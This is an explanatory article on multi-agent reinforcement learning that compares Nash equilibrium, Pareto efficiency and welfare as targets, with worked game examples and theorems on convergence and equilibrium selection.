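# Equilibrium selection and Pareto efficiency as targets for multi-agent reinforcement learning

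## Games, learning agents and two standards for judging outcomes

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to warehouse robots, board and video games, driving and electronic trading. Because each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do, no single score shows whether the group has learned well. Researchers usually borrow their standards from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another. The two most important here are Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and Pareto efficiency, in which no agent can gain unless another loses. They are easy to confuse, but an outcome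 can meet either one and fail the other. Many games also have more than one equilibrium. Equilibrium selection refers both to the question of which one the agents reach and to attempts to influence which one they reach.

### What the designer writes down

In reinforcement learning with a single agent, the state is the environment's current situation, and the actions are the moves open to the agent. The reward is the number the agent receives after each move, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. A good policy has a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

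The standard model for several agents is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It specifies the agents, the possible states, the actions available to each agent, a reward function for each agent and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions. At every step, all agents choose actions simultaneously, the environment moves to the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. A joint policy is one policy for each agent. With only one state and one step, the game reduces to a table of rewards, which is a matrix when there are two agents.

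*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the field's main textbook, gives the example of a warehouse with a hundred robots. A separate agent controls each robot and can turn it, drive it and pick items from the shelves. The designer could reward each agent for the orders its own robot completes, or give every agent the same reward whenever any robot completes an order. These are different games because the rewards differ, even though the warehouse and robots are the same.

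The simplest way to train such a group is to ignore the fact that it is a group. An independent learner updates its behaviour from its own actions, observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning, for instance, agent i keeps a table Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) with an estimate of the return from taking action aᵢ in state s. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it takes a random one to see what happens. After each step it corrects the entry it has just used:

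Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ]

Here rᵢ is the reward agent i received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the agent's own next actions a′, and α sets the size of the correction. The rule uses no other agent's reward. Other agents affect the update only through their influence on what happens next, and that influence keeps changing because they are learning too. The usual single-agent guarantees assume a stationary environment, so they no longer apply, and determining whether the group converges requires separate theorems.

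With one agent, the reward function defines the goal, since the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. A list of several reward functions does not define a goal, because raising one agent's return may lower another's and nothing in the list fixes how to trade them off. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) concludes that the goal has to be defined at the level of the whole system. Albrecht and colleagues build the same point into their definition of a learning problem, which pairs a game with a "solution concept", a property that the learned joint policy should have. The reward functions are part of the game, so the solution concept has to be chosen separately. The exception is a game in which every agent receives the same reward. Maximising that reward is then the obvious goal, and the remaining difficulty is getting separate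 learners to coordinate on it.

### Equilibrium, efficiency and welfare

Write π for a joint policy, Uᵢ(π) for agent i's expected return when everyone follows it, and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i. A policy πᵢ is a best response to π₋ᵢ if no other policy would earn agent i more against those same opponents or partners. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. In symbols, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

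Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π).

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided the agents may randomise. The definition also gives experimenters a test. They can freeze every policy but one, retrain that one as an ordinary single-agent problem, and see whether its return goes up. If it does, the group was not at an equilibrium. (If it does not, the result is only as good as the retraining.)

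*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a Nash equilibrium as a point where several single-agent improvement loops have stopped at once. This is probably the best intuition for why people expect independent learners to reach one. If all the learners stop changing their policies, and each has found its best reply to the others, they are at an equilibrium by definition. But the learners may never stop changing, or may stop without having found their best replies.

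A joint policy π is Pareto-efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other joint policy dominates it. A joint policy π′ dominates π if Uᵢ(π′) ≥ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i, with strict inequality for at least one. Pareto efficiency allows for any number of agents changing their policies together and depends on every agent's return, whereas the Nash condition covers only changes by one agent at a time and depends only on that agent's return. A joint policy that meets one condition therefore need not meet the other.

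Welfare is a single number that combines the agents' returns, and here it means the plain sum:

W(π) = U₁(π) + U₂(π) + … + Uₙ(π).

A joint policy with the highest welfare is always efficient, since any policy that dominated it would have a larger sum of returns. An efficient policy doesn't always have the highest welfare, as the next example shows. When some researchers care about how evenly rewards are distributed, they use the product of the returns or the return of the worst-off agent instead of the sum.

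### Two small games

In the prisoner's dilemma each agent either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The row agent's reward comes first in each cell.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better either way, and the same holds for the column agent, so (D, D) is the only equilibrium. It is also the only inefficient outcome. Both agents would earn more at (C, C), whereas any move away from (C, C) lowers at least one agent's reward, and any move away from (C, D) or (D, C) lowers the reward of the agent who has 5. Garrido-Merchán works through the same matrix and points out that a designer who asks for equilibrium in this game chooses a welfare of 2 over 6, perhaps without noticing.

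This result applies to a single round. If the same two agents play repeatedly and their policies can depend on past rounds, cooperation can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so defecting brings no net gain if the discount factor is at least one half. But memory adds equilibria without removing any, so permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

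Efficiency is also a weak standard. The outcome (C, D) is efficient even though it leaves one agent with nothing and its welfare is 5, below the maximum of 6. Welfare, as a sum, depends on the units of each agent's reward, so adding up rewards means deciding how much each agent's reward should count. Multiplying all the column agent's rewards by ten changes neither the equilibrium nor the set of efficient outcomes, but it moves the highest welfare from (C, C), now worth 33, to (C, D), now worth 50.

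The stag hunt, a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, has a different structure. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Albrecht and colleagues use these rewards:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag, a hunter earns 4 by joining in and 3 by going for the hare. If the other goes for the hare, a hunter earns 0 by going for the stag and 2 by going for the hare. The best reply is to match the other hunter, so (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both equilibria. (Stag, Stag) is the only efficient outcome because it gives each hunter the largest reward in the table. (Hare, Hare) is inefficient because both hunters would earn more by hunting the stag together, but neither can reach that outcome by switching alone. In a third equilibrium, which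 is also inefficient, each hunter goes for the stag with probability 2/3 and earns about 2.67 on average.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is inefficient, so agents can't reach an outcome that is both an equilibrium and Pareto efficient unless the game is changed, for instance by changing the rewards. The stag hunt needs no such change because one of its equilibria is already Pareto efficient, so the learners only have to reach that equilibrium.

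Efficiency does not help to judge outcomes in two-player zero-sum games, a large class that includes chess and rock-paper-scissors. In these games, one agent's reward is always the negative of the other's, so any gain for one is a loss for the other and every outcome is efficient. If two programs both play rock forever, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, but it is not an equilibrium because either program could start winning every round by switching to paper.

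### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two ways of ranking equilibria that conflict in the stag hunt. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every agent does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium, and some do better. In the stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) is payoff-dominant.

Risk dominance compares equilibria by how much agents lose if they are wrong about each other. In a coordination game with two agents and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the matching equilibrium with the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. At (Stag, Stag) a hunter who switches to the hare loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1. At (Hare, Hare) a hunter who switches to the stag loses 2 − 0 = 2, so the product is 4, and the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. When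 the two agents have the same rewards, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more on average against an agent that chooses by tossing a coin. Here the stag earns 2 on average and the hare earns 2.5. To prefer the stag, a hunter must believe that the other will hunt it with probability above two thirds.

Albrecht and colleagues explain risk dominance more loosely, as a higher guaranteed minimum, because hunting hare yields at least 2 while hunting stag may yield 0. In this matrix, that test picks the same equilibrium as comparing the products of losses, but the two tests can disagree. If the reward for a shared stag rises from 4 to 6, the product of losses at (Stag, Stag) becomes 9, so the stag equilibrium becomes risk-dominant even though hunting hare still has the better worst case. It is sensible to keep the two concepts separate, as *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning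 and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) does by using "maximin" for the equilibrium that protects best against the worst case.

Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players of the stag hunt would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but in 1995 Harsanyi adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead. Their disagreement was about what reasonable players ought to do, not about how a learning rule actually behaves.

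### What people want from the whole

Every standard so far uses only the agents' own rewards. Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each use a pricing program whose reward is that station's profit. Let C mean keeping the price high and D mean undercutting, and let the profits be those of the prisoner's dilemma. The outcome (C, C) is efficient and has the highest welfare by these standards, but this cooperation amounts to price fixing, and drivers would much prefer (D, D). Neither reward function includes the cost to drivers, so a calculation over the two stations leaves it out.

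An external objective is what a designer, user or affected person wants from the whole system, stated separately from the agents' rewards. It might be low prices, high welfare, a fair split, or acceptable behaviour when an agent breaks down. Different people can have different external objectives. For example, a company that owned both stations would want the high price.

Researchers have long separated some of these aims. "If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?" (2007), by Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager, argued that researchers in the field should be clear about what they are trying to achieve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws five criteria from it: convergence to a fixed policy when all agents use the same method, optimal responses to opponents that do not change, convergence to an equilibrium, a guarantee of at least the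 equilibrium payoff, and social welfare. The list treats equilibrium and welfare as separate criteria, and according to the survey no existing algorithm meets all five in general games. Garrido-Merchán traces much of the confusion to a difference between disciplines. Game theorists treat an equilibrium as a condition that a consistent account of rational play must satisfy, whether or not players ever reach it. Reinforcement learning researchers treat it as the outcome an algorithm should reach, though whether it is the right target is disputed.

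This leaves three questions. In which games do independent learners reach a Nash equilibrium? When there are several equilibria, which one do they reach, and is it efficient? Does reaching an equilibrium or an efficient outcome give designers, users and affected people what they want?

There are several kinds of evidence. Theorems prove results only for the games and learning rules they assume, and often only in the limit of infinite play. Training experiments show what particular algorithms do in environments that researchers built. Pricing algorithms provide evidence from real markets, but outside economists typically see the prices and have to guess the reward functions. Studies with people can show how humans play these games, how well they play with trained agents, and which outcomes they prefer. The question of what people want also requires argument, because measuring what agents do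 cannot by itself settle what they should do.

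## Theorems on when independent learners reach a Nash equilibrium

A proof that independent learners reach a Nash equilibrium must show that their policies converge and that each final policy is a best response to the others. No learner could then gain by changing its policy alone.

### What a resting point guarantees

Many learners follow a gradient, meaning that at each step an agent shifts its policy slightly in the direction that increases its own expected reward fastest. In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, first presented in 2000, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) proved that if the policies of two such learners converge in a one-step game with two actions each, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that, in these games, an agent's expected reward is linear in the probability that it plays its first action when the other agent's policy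 is held fixed. If another probability would earn more, a small step towards it also earns more, so the agent is still changing its policy.

When the policy is a neural network, reward is a nonconcave function of the network's parameters, so the gradient can be zero at a local maximum even when a higher one exists elsewhere. A point is a local Nash equilibrium if no agent gains from a small change to its own policy, even though a larger change might increase its reward. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) showed in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that gradient learners can settle at points that are not even local Nash equilibria.

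In one instance of their construction, restated in terms of rewards, two agents each pick a number. Agent 1 receives −x₁² − 2x₁x₂ and agent 2 receives ½x₂² + 2x₁x₂. At (0, 0), the slope of each agent's reward in its own number is zero, so gradient learners stay there. But while agent 1 plays 0, agent 2 receives ½x₂², so 0 is the worst number it could pick. The pair still returns to (0, 0) after a small disturbance. If agent 2 drifts up a little, agent 1 responds by moving below zero, and once x₁ is negative enough, agent 2's reward falls as x₂ rises, which drives it back down. Mazumdar and colleagues found that gradient learners can also settle at such points in zero-sum games.

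### Two agents with two actions

The smallest games are simple enough for a complete answer. Let α be the probability that the row agent plays its first action and β the same for the column agent. Write r₁₂ for the row agent's reward when it plays its first action and the column agent plays its second, and c₁₂ for the column agent's reward in that case. The two slopes are

row agent: βu − (r₂₂ − r₁₂), where u = r₁₁ + r₂₂ − r₁₂ − r₂₁

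column agent: αu′ − (c₂₂ − c₂₁), where u′ = c₁₁ + c₂₂ − c₁₂ − c₂₁.

Each agent's slope depends only on the other agent's strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation as the first action, the row agent's slope is −β − 1, which is negative whatever the column agent does. The same holds for the column agent, so both probabilities of cooperating fall to zero and the pair reaches mutual defection from any starting point. In the stag hunt the slope is 3β − 2, so an agent's probability of hunting stag rises when the other hunts stag with probability above two thirds and falls when that probability is below two thirds. From almost every starting point, the pair converges to one of the two pure equilibria.

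Singh and colleagues proved that in every two-agent, two-action game, the average rewards of two gradient learners converge to the rewards of some Nash equilibrium. The policies also converge, unless u and u′ have opposite signs and the point where both slopes vanish lies strictly inside the square of possible policies, in which case the learners can circle that point forever. The theorem is exact for infinitely small steps and extends to finite steps that shrink at a suitable rate, for example as 1/k^(2/3) at step k.

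In this setting each agent knows the other's current probabilities, so it can compute its slope, whereas an independent learner has to estimate the slope from its own rewards. Mazumdar and colleagues extended several of their results to such noisy estimates, provided the errors average out to zero. Having more actions is a bigger obstacle. Fictitious play is an old rule in which each agent plays the best reply to the average of the other's past actions, and Garrido-Merchán notes that even these averages can fail to converge in larger games that are not zero-sum.

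### Cycling in zero-sum games

Matching pennies is the standard example of circling. Two agents each show heads or tails. The row agent wins 1 from the column agent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability ½. Here the row agent's slope is 4(β − ½) and the column agent's is −4(α − ½), which are the equations of motion around a circle. If the row agent starts by showing heads with probability 0.7 and the column agent with probability 0.5, they always stay 0.2 away from the equilibrium. The row agent's expected reward is 4(α − ½)(β − ½), which is positive on half the circle and negative on the other half. It averages zero, the same as at the equilibrium.

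With steps of a fixed size, the circle becomes an outward spiral. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents pick numbers x and y and receive xy and −xy. Each step of size 0.1 multiplies their distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) by about 1.005, so 200 steps take them from a distance of 1.41 to 3.83. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

The same happens in rock-paper-scissors under multiplicative weights, a rule that raises the probability of each action exponentially with the reward it would have earned so far. In Garrido-Merchán's run, both agents started close to the equilibrium, where each action has probability one third. Over 2,000 steps, the first agent's probability of playing rock fell from 0.4 to 0.138, and a standard measure of the pair's divergence from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.20.

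The average of the policies over time converges, but the individual policies may not. In fictitious play on matching pennies, the share of heads after 20,000 rounds was 0.5025 for both agents, although in every round each agent had a definite action that an opponent could have predicted and beaten. So the last saved policy of a training run may be easy to exploit even when the average of all saved policies is nearly an equilibrium. The training curve doesn't reveal this problem, because rewards can stay near zero while the two policies cycle together.

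Modified learning rules can make the current policies converge too. In the game with rewards xy and −xy, suppose each agent takes a trial step, measures its slope there, and applies that slope at its original position. Each step then multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by 0.995, so it falls from 1.41 to 0.52 over 200 steps. Ordinary gradient learners with suitable step sizes also reach the equilibrium in monotone games, which have only one. In these games, each agent's returns to moving further in one direction diminish fast enough to overcome the rotation.

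### Strict and mixed equilibria

An equilibrium is strict if every agent's action is its only best reply. Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt are strict. Each agent's best reply stays the same if the others change their policies slightly, so learners that start near a strict equilibrium keep moving towards it. Researchers have proved that, for several standard families of learning rules in one-step games with finitely many actions, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, meaning that learning converges to them from any nearby start. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) reviews these results and explains why mixed equilibria, in which agents randomise, behave differently.

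Close to an equilibrium, a matrix describes the learners' motion. Each entry is the effect of a change in one agent's policy on the slope of an agent's reward. The diagonal entries are zero because an agent's reward is linear in its own probabilities, so its slope does not depend on them. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so here they sum to zero. Learners move toward the equilibrium along directions where the eigenvalue has a negative real part, and away from it where the real part is positive. A mixed equilibrium that attracts learners in one direction must therefore repel them in another. At best, learners circle it, as in matching pennies, where the eigenvalues are 4i and −4i. The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt has eigenvalues 3 and −3, so learners that start almost exactly there usually drift away to one of the pure equilibria.

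Mazumdar and colleagues proved that, in smooth games with small enough steps, gradient learners started at random have zero probability of converging to an equilibrium of this second kind, which attracts them in some directions and repels them in others. They also sampled linear-quadratic games, a benchmark in which states change linearly with the actions and costs are quadratic, and found many in which gradient learners avoid the Nash equilibrium. Gradient learning does solve the single-agent linear-quadratic problem.

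Making agents slightly imprecise can stop them from circling. So and Ma studied agents that repeatedly move a fraction of the way towards a smoothed best reply, which makes better actions more likely without making the best one certain. Around the equilibrium of matching pennies, and others where circling is the worst that can happen, these agents settle close to the equilibrium if the fraction is small enough. Such equilibria also have a kind of Pareto efficiency. Getting closer to the equilibrium requires less smoothing, which requires smaller steps and so slower learning.

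### Potential games

There is one large class of games in which learning cannot go round in circles. A game is a potential game if a single function φ records how much any agent gains by changing alone:

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π) = φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − φ(π)

for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′. If agents take turns to switch to a better action, every switch raises φ. With finitely many joint actions φ cannot rise forever, so the switching stops, and it can only stop where no agent can gain alone. The proof therefore shows both that learning ends and that it ends at a Nash equilibrium.

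A game in which all agents receive the same reward is a potential game, with that reward as φ. In other potential games, φ need not measure anything good for the group. The prisoner's dilemma has a potential of 0 when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. As the agents switch to defection one at a time, the potential rises while welfare drops from 6 to 5 to 2. Matching pennies has no potential. From any pair of coins, the loser can gain 2 by turning its coin over, then the other agent can do the same, and after four such moves the coins are back where they started. A potential would have to increase with every move, yet return to its original value after the fourth, which is impossible.

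This proof depends on the agents taking turns. Suppose one hunter goes for the stag and the other for the hare, and both keep switching at the same time to the best reply to the other's last action. They will swap actions forever, even though the stag hunt is a potential game. Learners that move in small steps avoid this. If every agent follows the gradient of its own reward, together they climb φ, and none of them needs to know that φ exists. Mazumdar and colleagues showed that in smooth potential games this rules out cycles and chaos, and that all stable resting points are local Nash equilibria, so no agent can get stuck in a valley of its own reward here either.

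In a stochastic game, changing a policy also changes which states the agents visit later, so a Markov potential game has to satisfy the equation for expected returns over the whole course of play. Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2022 that independent policy-gradient learners reach a Nash equilibrium in such games. Garrido-Merchán includes this result among the few firm guarantees for independent training. The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state, but a robot with a camera or a driver in traffic sees only part of it.

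*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) removed that assumption for games with decoupled dynamics. In these games, each agent has a hidden state that only its own actions affect, and the agents interact only through their rewards. One example is devices transmitting over a shared radio channel. Each agent's policy depends on its last m observations and actions. In each iteration, the agent plays a batch of episodes, uses them to estimate how its own situation changes and what its actions earn, and then shifts its policy partway towards the action that looks best. The agents never communicate, but they agree beforehand to run the same algorithm.

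The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The rewards at each step have a potential.
- Old information loses its value quickly: with each new observation, the difference between any two beliefs about the hidden state shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ρ.
- Every observation has some minimum probability in every state.
- The policies tried during learning visit the situations that a best reply would visit often enough.

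Under these conditions, with high probability, at least one of the joint policies produced during training, though not necessarily the last, is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The bound on the number of episodes needed does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, which is the main advance over earlier methods, but it grows very fast with the length of the window. With two actions, a minimum observation probability of 0.1, a target accuracy of 0.1 and a window of 21 steps, the number of episodes that guarantees success in each iteration exceeds 10⁹⁹. This is a worst-case figure, and Jordan and Kamgarpour observed convergence in simulations of two small environments. It is still an open question whether a similar result holds when agents affect one another's states.

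### Why no rule works in every game

All these positive results depend on a special structure in the game, so they leave open whether some learning rule could reach a Nash equilibrium without it. A learning rule is uncoupled if it does not depend on the other agents' rewards, and completely uncoupled if it does not use their actions either. Independent learners are completely uncoupled.

In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game if it runs in continuous time, is smooth and deterministic, and depends only on the agents' current policies. The result holds even for families of games in which each game has just one equilibrium, so the failure to converge does not come from having several equilibria to choose from.

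In matching pennies and similar two-action games, the row agent's equilibrium probability is α* = (c₂₂ − c₂₁)/u′, where every term on the right comes from the column agent's rewards. At equilibrium the row agent is indifferent between its own actions, so its own rewards do not favour one mixture over another. The difficulty is that it has to find the mixture that keeps the column agent indifferent without knowing the column agent's rewards. Neither agent has enough information to work out the equilibrium alone, although they do together.

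Randomness and memory restore some convergence guarantees. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell studied play in separate rounds and gave a rule that uses the last two. An agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between those two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Eventually the agents play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row by chance, and they stay there. This works in every game that has a pure equilibrium, whereas no uncoupled rule with only one round of memory does. With one round of memory, an agent cannot tell whether the others are also playing best replies, and in some games this keeps play from reaching the equilibrium.

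This is only a weak success, though. With ten agents, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the agents hit the equilibrium in about one of every thousand fully random rounds, and they have to do so twice in a row. They also need to see one another's actions. For mixed equilibria, there is still no uncoupled rule with finite memory that makes the agents' probabilities converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

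Jason Milionis and co-authors proved in 2023 that, for some games, no continuous rule that maps the current joint policy to the next one leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. This holds even for rules that are not uncoupled. So and Ma cite this result and Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem as reasons to ask which equilibria players can find at all.

Reaching a Nash equilibrium can also take too long. Computer scientists established in the 2000s that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in reasonable time in every two-player game. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) applies this result to learning. If some set of learners always converged quickly, a computer could find the equilibrium quickly by simulating them. This limit applies even to learners that share all their information. It is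 a worst-case result, so learning could still be fast in particular classes of games.

### What no-regret learning guarantees instead

A weaker goal is within reach in every game. After T rounds, an agent's regret is the extra reward it would have collected by playing its best single action throughout, with everyone else's actions left as they were:

Rᵢ(T) = maxₐ Σₜ [ uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵗ) ].

Here aᵗ is the joint action in round t, a₋ᵢᵗ is the other agents' actions in that round, and uᵢ is agent i's reward. A learning rule has no regret if the average Rᵢ(T)/T falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other agents do. Multiplicative weights is one such rule, and the bound in Hartline implies that its expected regret is below 0.017 per round with two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds.

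That version requires the reward that every action would have earned. An independent learner sees only the reward of the action it took, so it uses estimates instead. For the action it took, the estimate is the reward divided by the probability of choosing that action. For every other action, the estimate is zero. These estimates are noisy but correct on average, as long as the agent tries every action occasionally. The best bound that Hartline reports for this method is about 0.031 per round in the same example. So no-regret learning, unlike convergence to Nash equilibrium, is possible for completely uncoupled learners in any one-step game played repeatedly.

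If all agents have no regret, the distribution of their past joint actions approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution over joint actions in which no agent expects to gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. The proof is immediate because averaging the no-regret condition over rounds gives the equilibrium condition. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but many coarse correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria because they allow the agents' actions to be correlated.

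Garrido-Merchán gives an example in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose two programs always make the same move as each other, and play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. They tie every round and earn zero. Neither program has any regret, because any fixed action would win, lose and tie equally often and so also earn zero. But this is not a Nash equilibrium, because that requires the agents to randomise independently. A program that replaced each of its moves with the move that beats it would win every round.

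Hartline writes that Nash and coarse correlated equilibria coincide in two-player zero-sum games. This is true of each agent's own move frequencies and of the rewards, but not of the joint distribution. The example is consistent with this, because each program uses its three moves equally often, as in the Nash equilibrium. Time averages converge in these games for the same reason. If neither agent has regret, neither could have earned more by playing a fixed action against the other's average policy. Since one agent's gain is the other's loss, the two average policies must be best replies to each other.

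That reasoning fails outside zero-sum games. Suppose two hunters both go for the stag half the time and both go for the hare the other half. Each earns 3 on average. If one of them instead always hunted the stag while the other didn't change, he would earn 2, and if he always hunted the hare he would earn 2.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But the hunters' average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because the best reply to a hunter who independently chooses the stag half the time is to hunt the hare every time.

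Swap regret, a stricter form of regret, excludes the rock-paper-scissors example. It compares an agent's payoff with what it would have earned by consistently replacing one action with another, such as playing paper whenever it played rock. Learners without swap regret approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its action, even after learning which action it was due to play. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to build such a learner by running one ordinary no-regret learner for each action and combining their outputs. The hunters also have no swap regret, so eliminating swap regret still does not bring learners to a Nash equilibrium in general.

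In the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary no-regret learning drives the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates to zero, because defecting would have earned the agent at least 1 more in each of those rounds. This comparison holds the other agent's actions fixed, so it ignores retaliation. Two agents who cooperate because each would retaliate against a defection therefore have a regret of 2 per round, even though sufficiently patient agents would lose by switching to defection.

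Even the weaker goal of finding a coarse correlated equilibrium becomes computationally hard in stochastic games, which have multiple states, if the policies may depend only on the current state. Known methods instead produce policies that depend on past play and on randomness that all agents can observe. Learners that store only action values face a further obstacle. In 2005, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues found pairs of games, with two agents and two states, that have identical equilibrium action values but different equilibrium policies. An agent that chose its policy from those values alone would have to behave the same way in both games, so it would be wrong in at least one.

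## Theorems on which equilibrium learners select

In the stag hunt, each hunter receives a reward of 4 at the stag equilibrium and 2 at the hare equilibrium, yet many learning rules usually end at the hare equilibrium. A learner compares its own two actions given what its partner does now, so it learns which action currently gives the higher reward, but not which equilibrium is better.

If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the expected reward from hunting stag exceeds that from hunting hare by 3q − 2, so stag is the better choice only if q is above 2/3. A hunter who is unsure what the partner will do is better off hunting hare.

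### Starting points

Let p and q be the probabilities that the two learners hunt stag. Under exact gradient learning, p changes at rate 3q − 2 and q at rate 3p − 2. Adding the rates shows that p + q changes at rate 3(p + q) − 4, so it rises if it starts above 4/3 and falls if it starts below. Subtracting them shows that the gap between p and q shrinks. A pair therefore reaches the stag equilibrium only if its starting probabilities add up to more than 4/3. In the unit square of possible starts, these pairs fill a corner triangle with two sides of length 2/3 and an area of 2/9. From uniformly random starts, about 22% of pairs end at stag and 78% at hare.

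Two learners that start at 50:50, as untrained policies roughly do, have stag probabilities that sum to 1, and they end at hare. At the start each earns 2.25 on average, more than the 2 it earns after training. If one of them raised its stag probability by 0.01, it would lose 0.005 and its partner would gain 0.025. If both did so, both would gain. But each learner follows the gradient of its own reward with the partner's policy held fixed, so its update doesn't include the partner's gain.

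Raising the reward for a shared stag from 4 to 6 enlarges the stag basin from 22% to 68% of starting points, because hunting stag then has the higher expected reward whenever the partner hunts it with probability above 2/5. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) interprets the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric game with two actions as the one with the larger basin.

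How much larger hare's basin is depends on the learning rule. Under replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the agent's average. Garrido-Merchán notes that some simple reinforcement learning rules follow these dynamics when their learning steps are very small. For a stag hunt with the same gains from switching as this one, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) calculated the exact basin sizes in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*: 26.36% of starting points lead to stag and 73.64% to hare.

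Some pairs of learners end at different equilibria under the two rules. Learners that start with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 of hunting stag go to hare under exact gradient learning, because the probabilities sum to only 1.3. They go to stag under replicator dynamics, where a learner whose probability is near 0 or 1 changes slowly, so the first learner is still hunting stag most of the time when the second shifts to stag.

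Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, measured basins by simulation. Ordinary policy gradient reached stag from 27.0% of the starting policies on a 21 × 21 grid. A rule that also accounted for how each agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns raised this to 42.6%, but more than half of the starts still led to hare.

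One change to the rewards shows how little the learners' updates have to do with the quality of an equilibrium. Take 3 away from a hunter's reward whenever the partner goes for the stag:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A hunter loses the 3 whichever action it takes, so its gain from switching actions is unchanged and gradient learners follow the same paths as before. But the hare equilibrium is now the best outcome for both hunters, so the learners cannot be choosing the better equilibrium in both games.

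### Persistent mistakes

In the results so far, the starting point determines which equilibrium the agents reach. If agents keep exploring, no outcome is permanent, because a run of mistakes can move them from one equilibrium to the other. It is then more useful to measure the share of time they spend at each. In 1990, Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young defined an outcome as stochastically stable if its long-run share of time does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer.

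Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob applied this idea in 1993 to a population whose members meet in random pairs. Each member plays the best reply to what the population did last, except that with a small probability it picks an action at random. In a population of 100 that hunts stag, about 34 members have to switch to hare by mistake at the same time before hare becomes the best reply for everyone else. Returning to stag takes about 67 simultaneous mistakes. When mistakes are rare, 34 at once are far more likely than 67, so the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

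Young obtained the same result that year for agents that reply to a random sample of past rounds. With a sample of ten, hare becomes the best reply once the partner has hunted hare in four of the sampled rounds, but an agent returns to stag only after seeing stag in seven.

Log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume introduced to game theory in 1993, gives exact percentages. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) sets out the steps. At each one, chance selects a single agent to revise its action while all the others repeat theirs. The selected agent picks an action with probability proportional to

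exp(reward / noise),

where the reward is what that action would earn against the others' current actions. With a lot of noise the choice is nearly random, and with very little it is nearly always the best reply.

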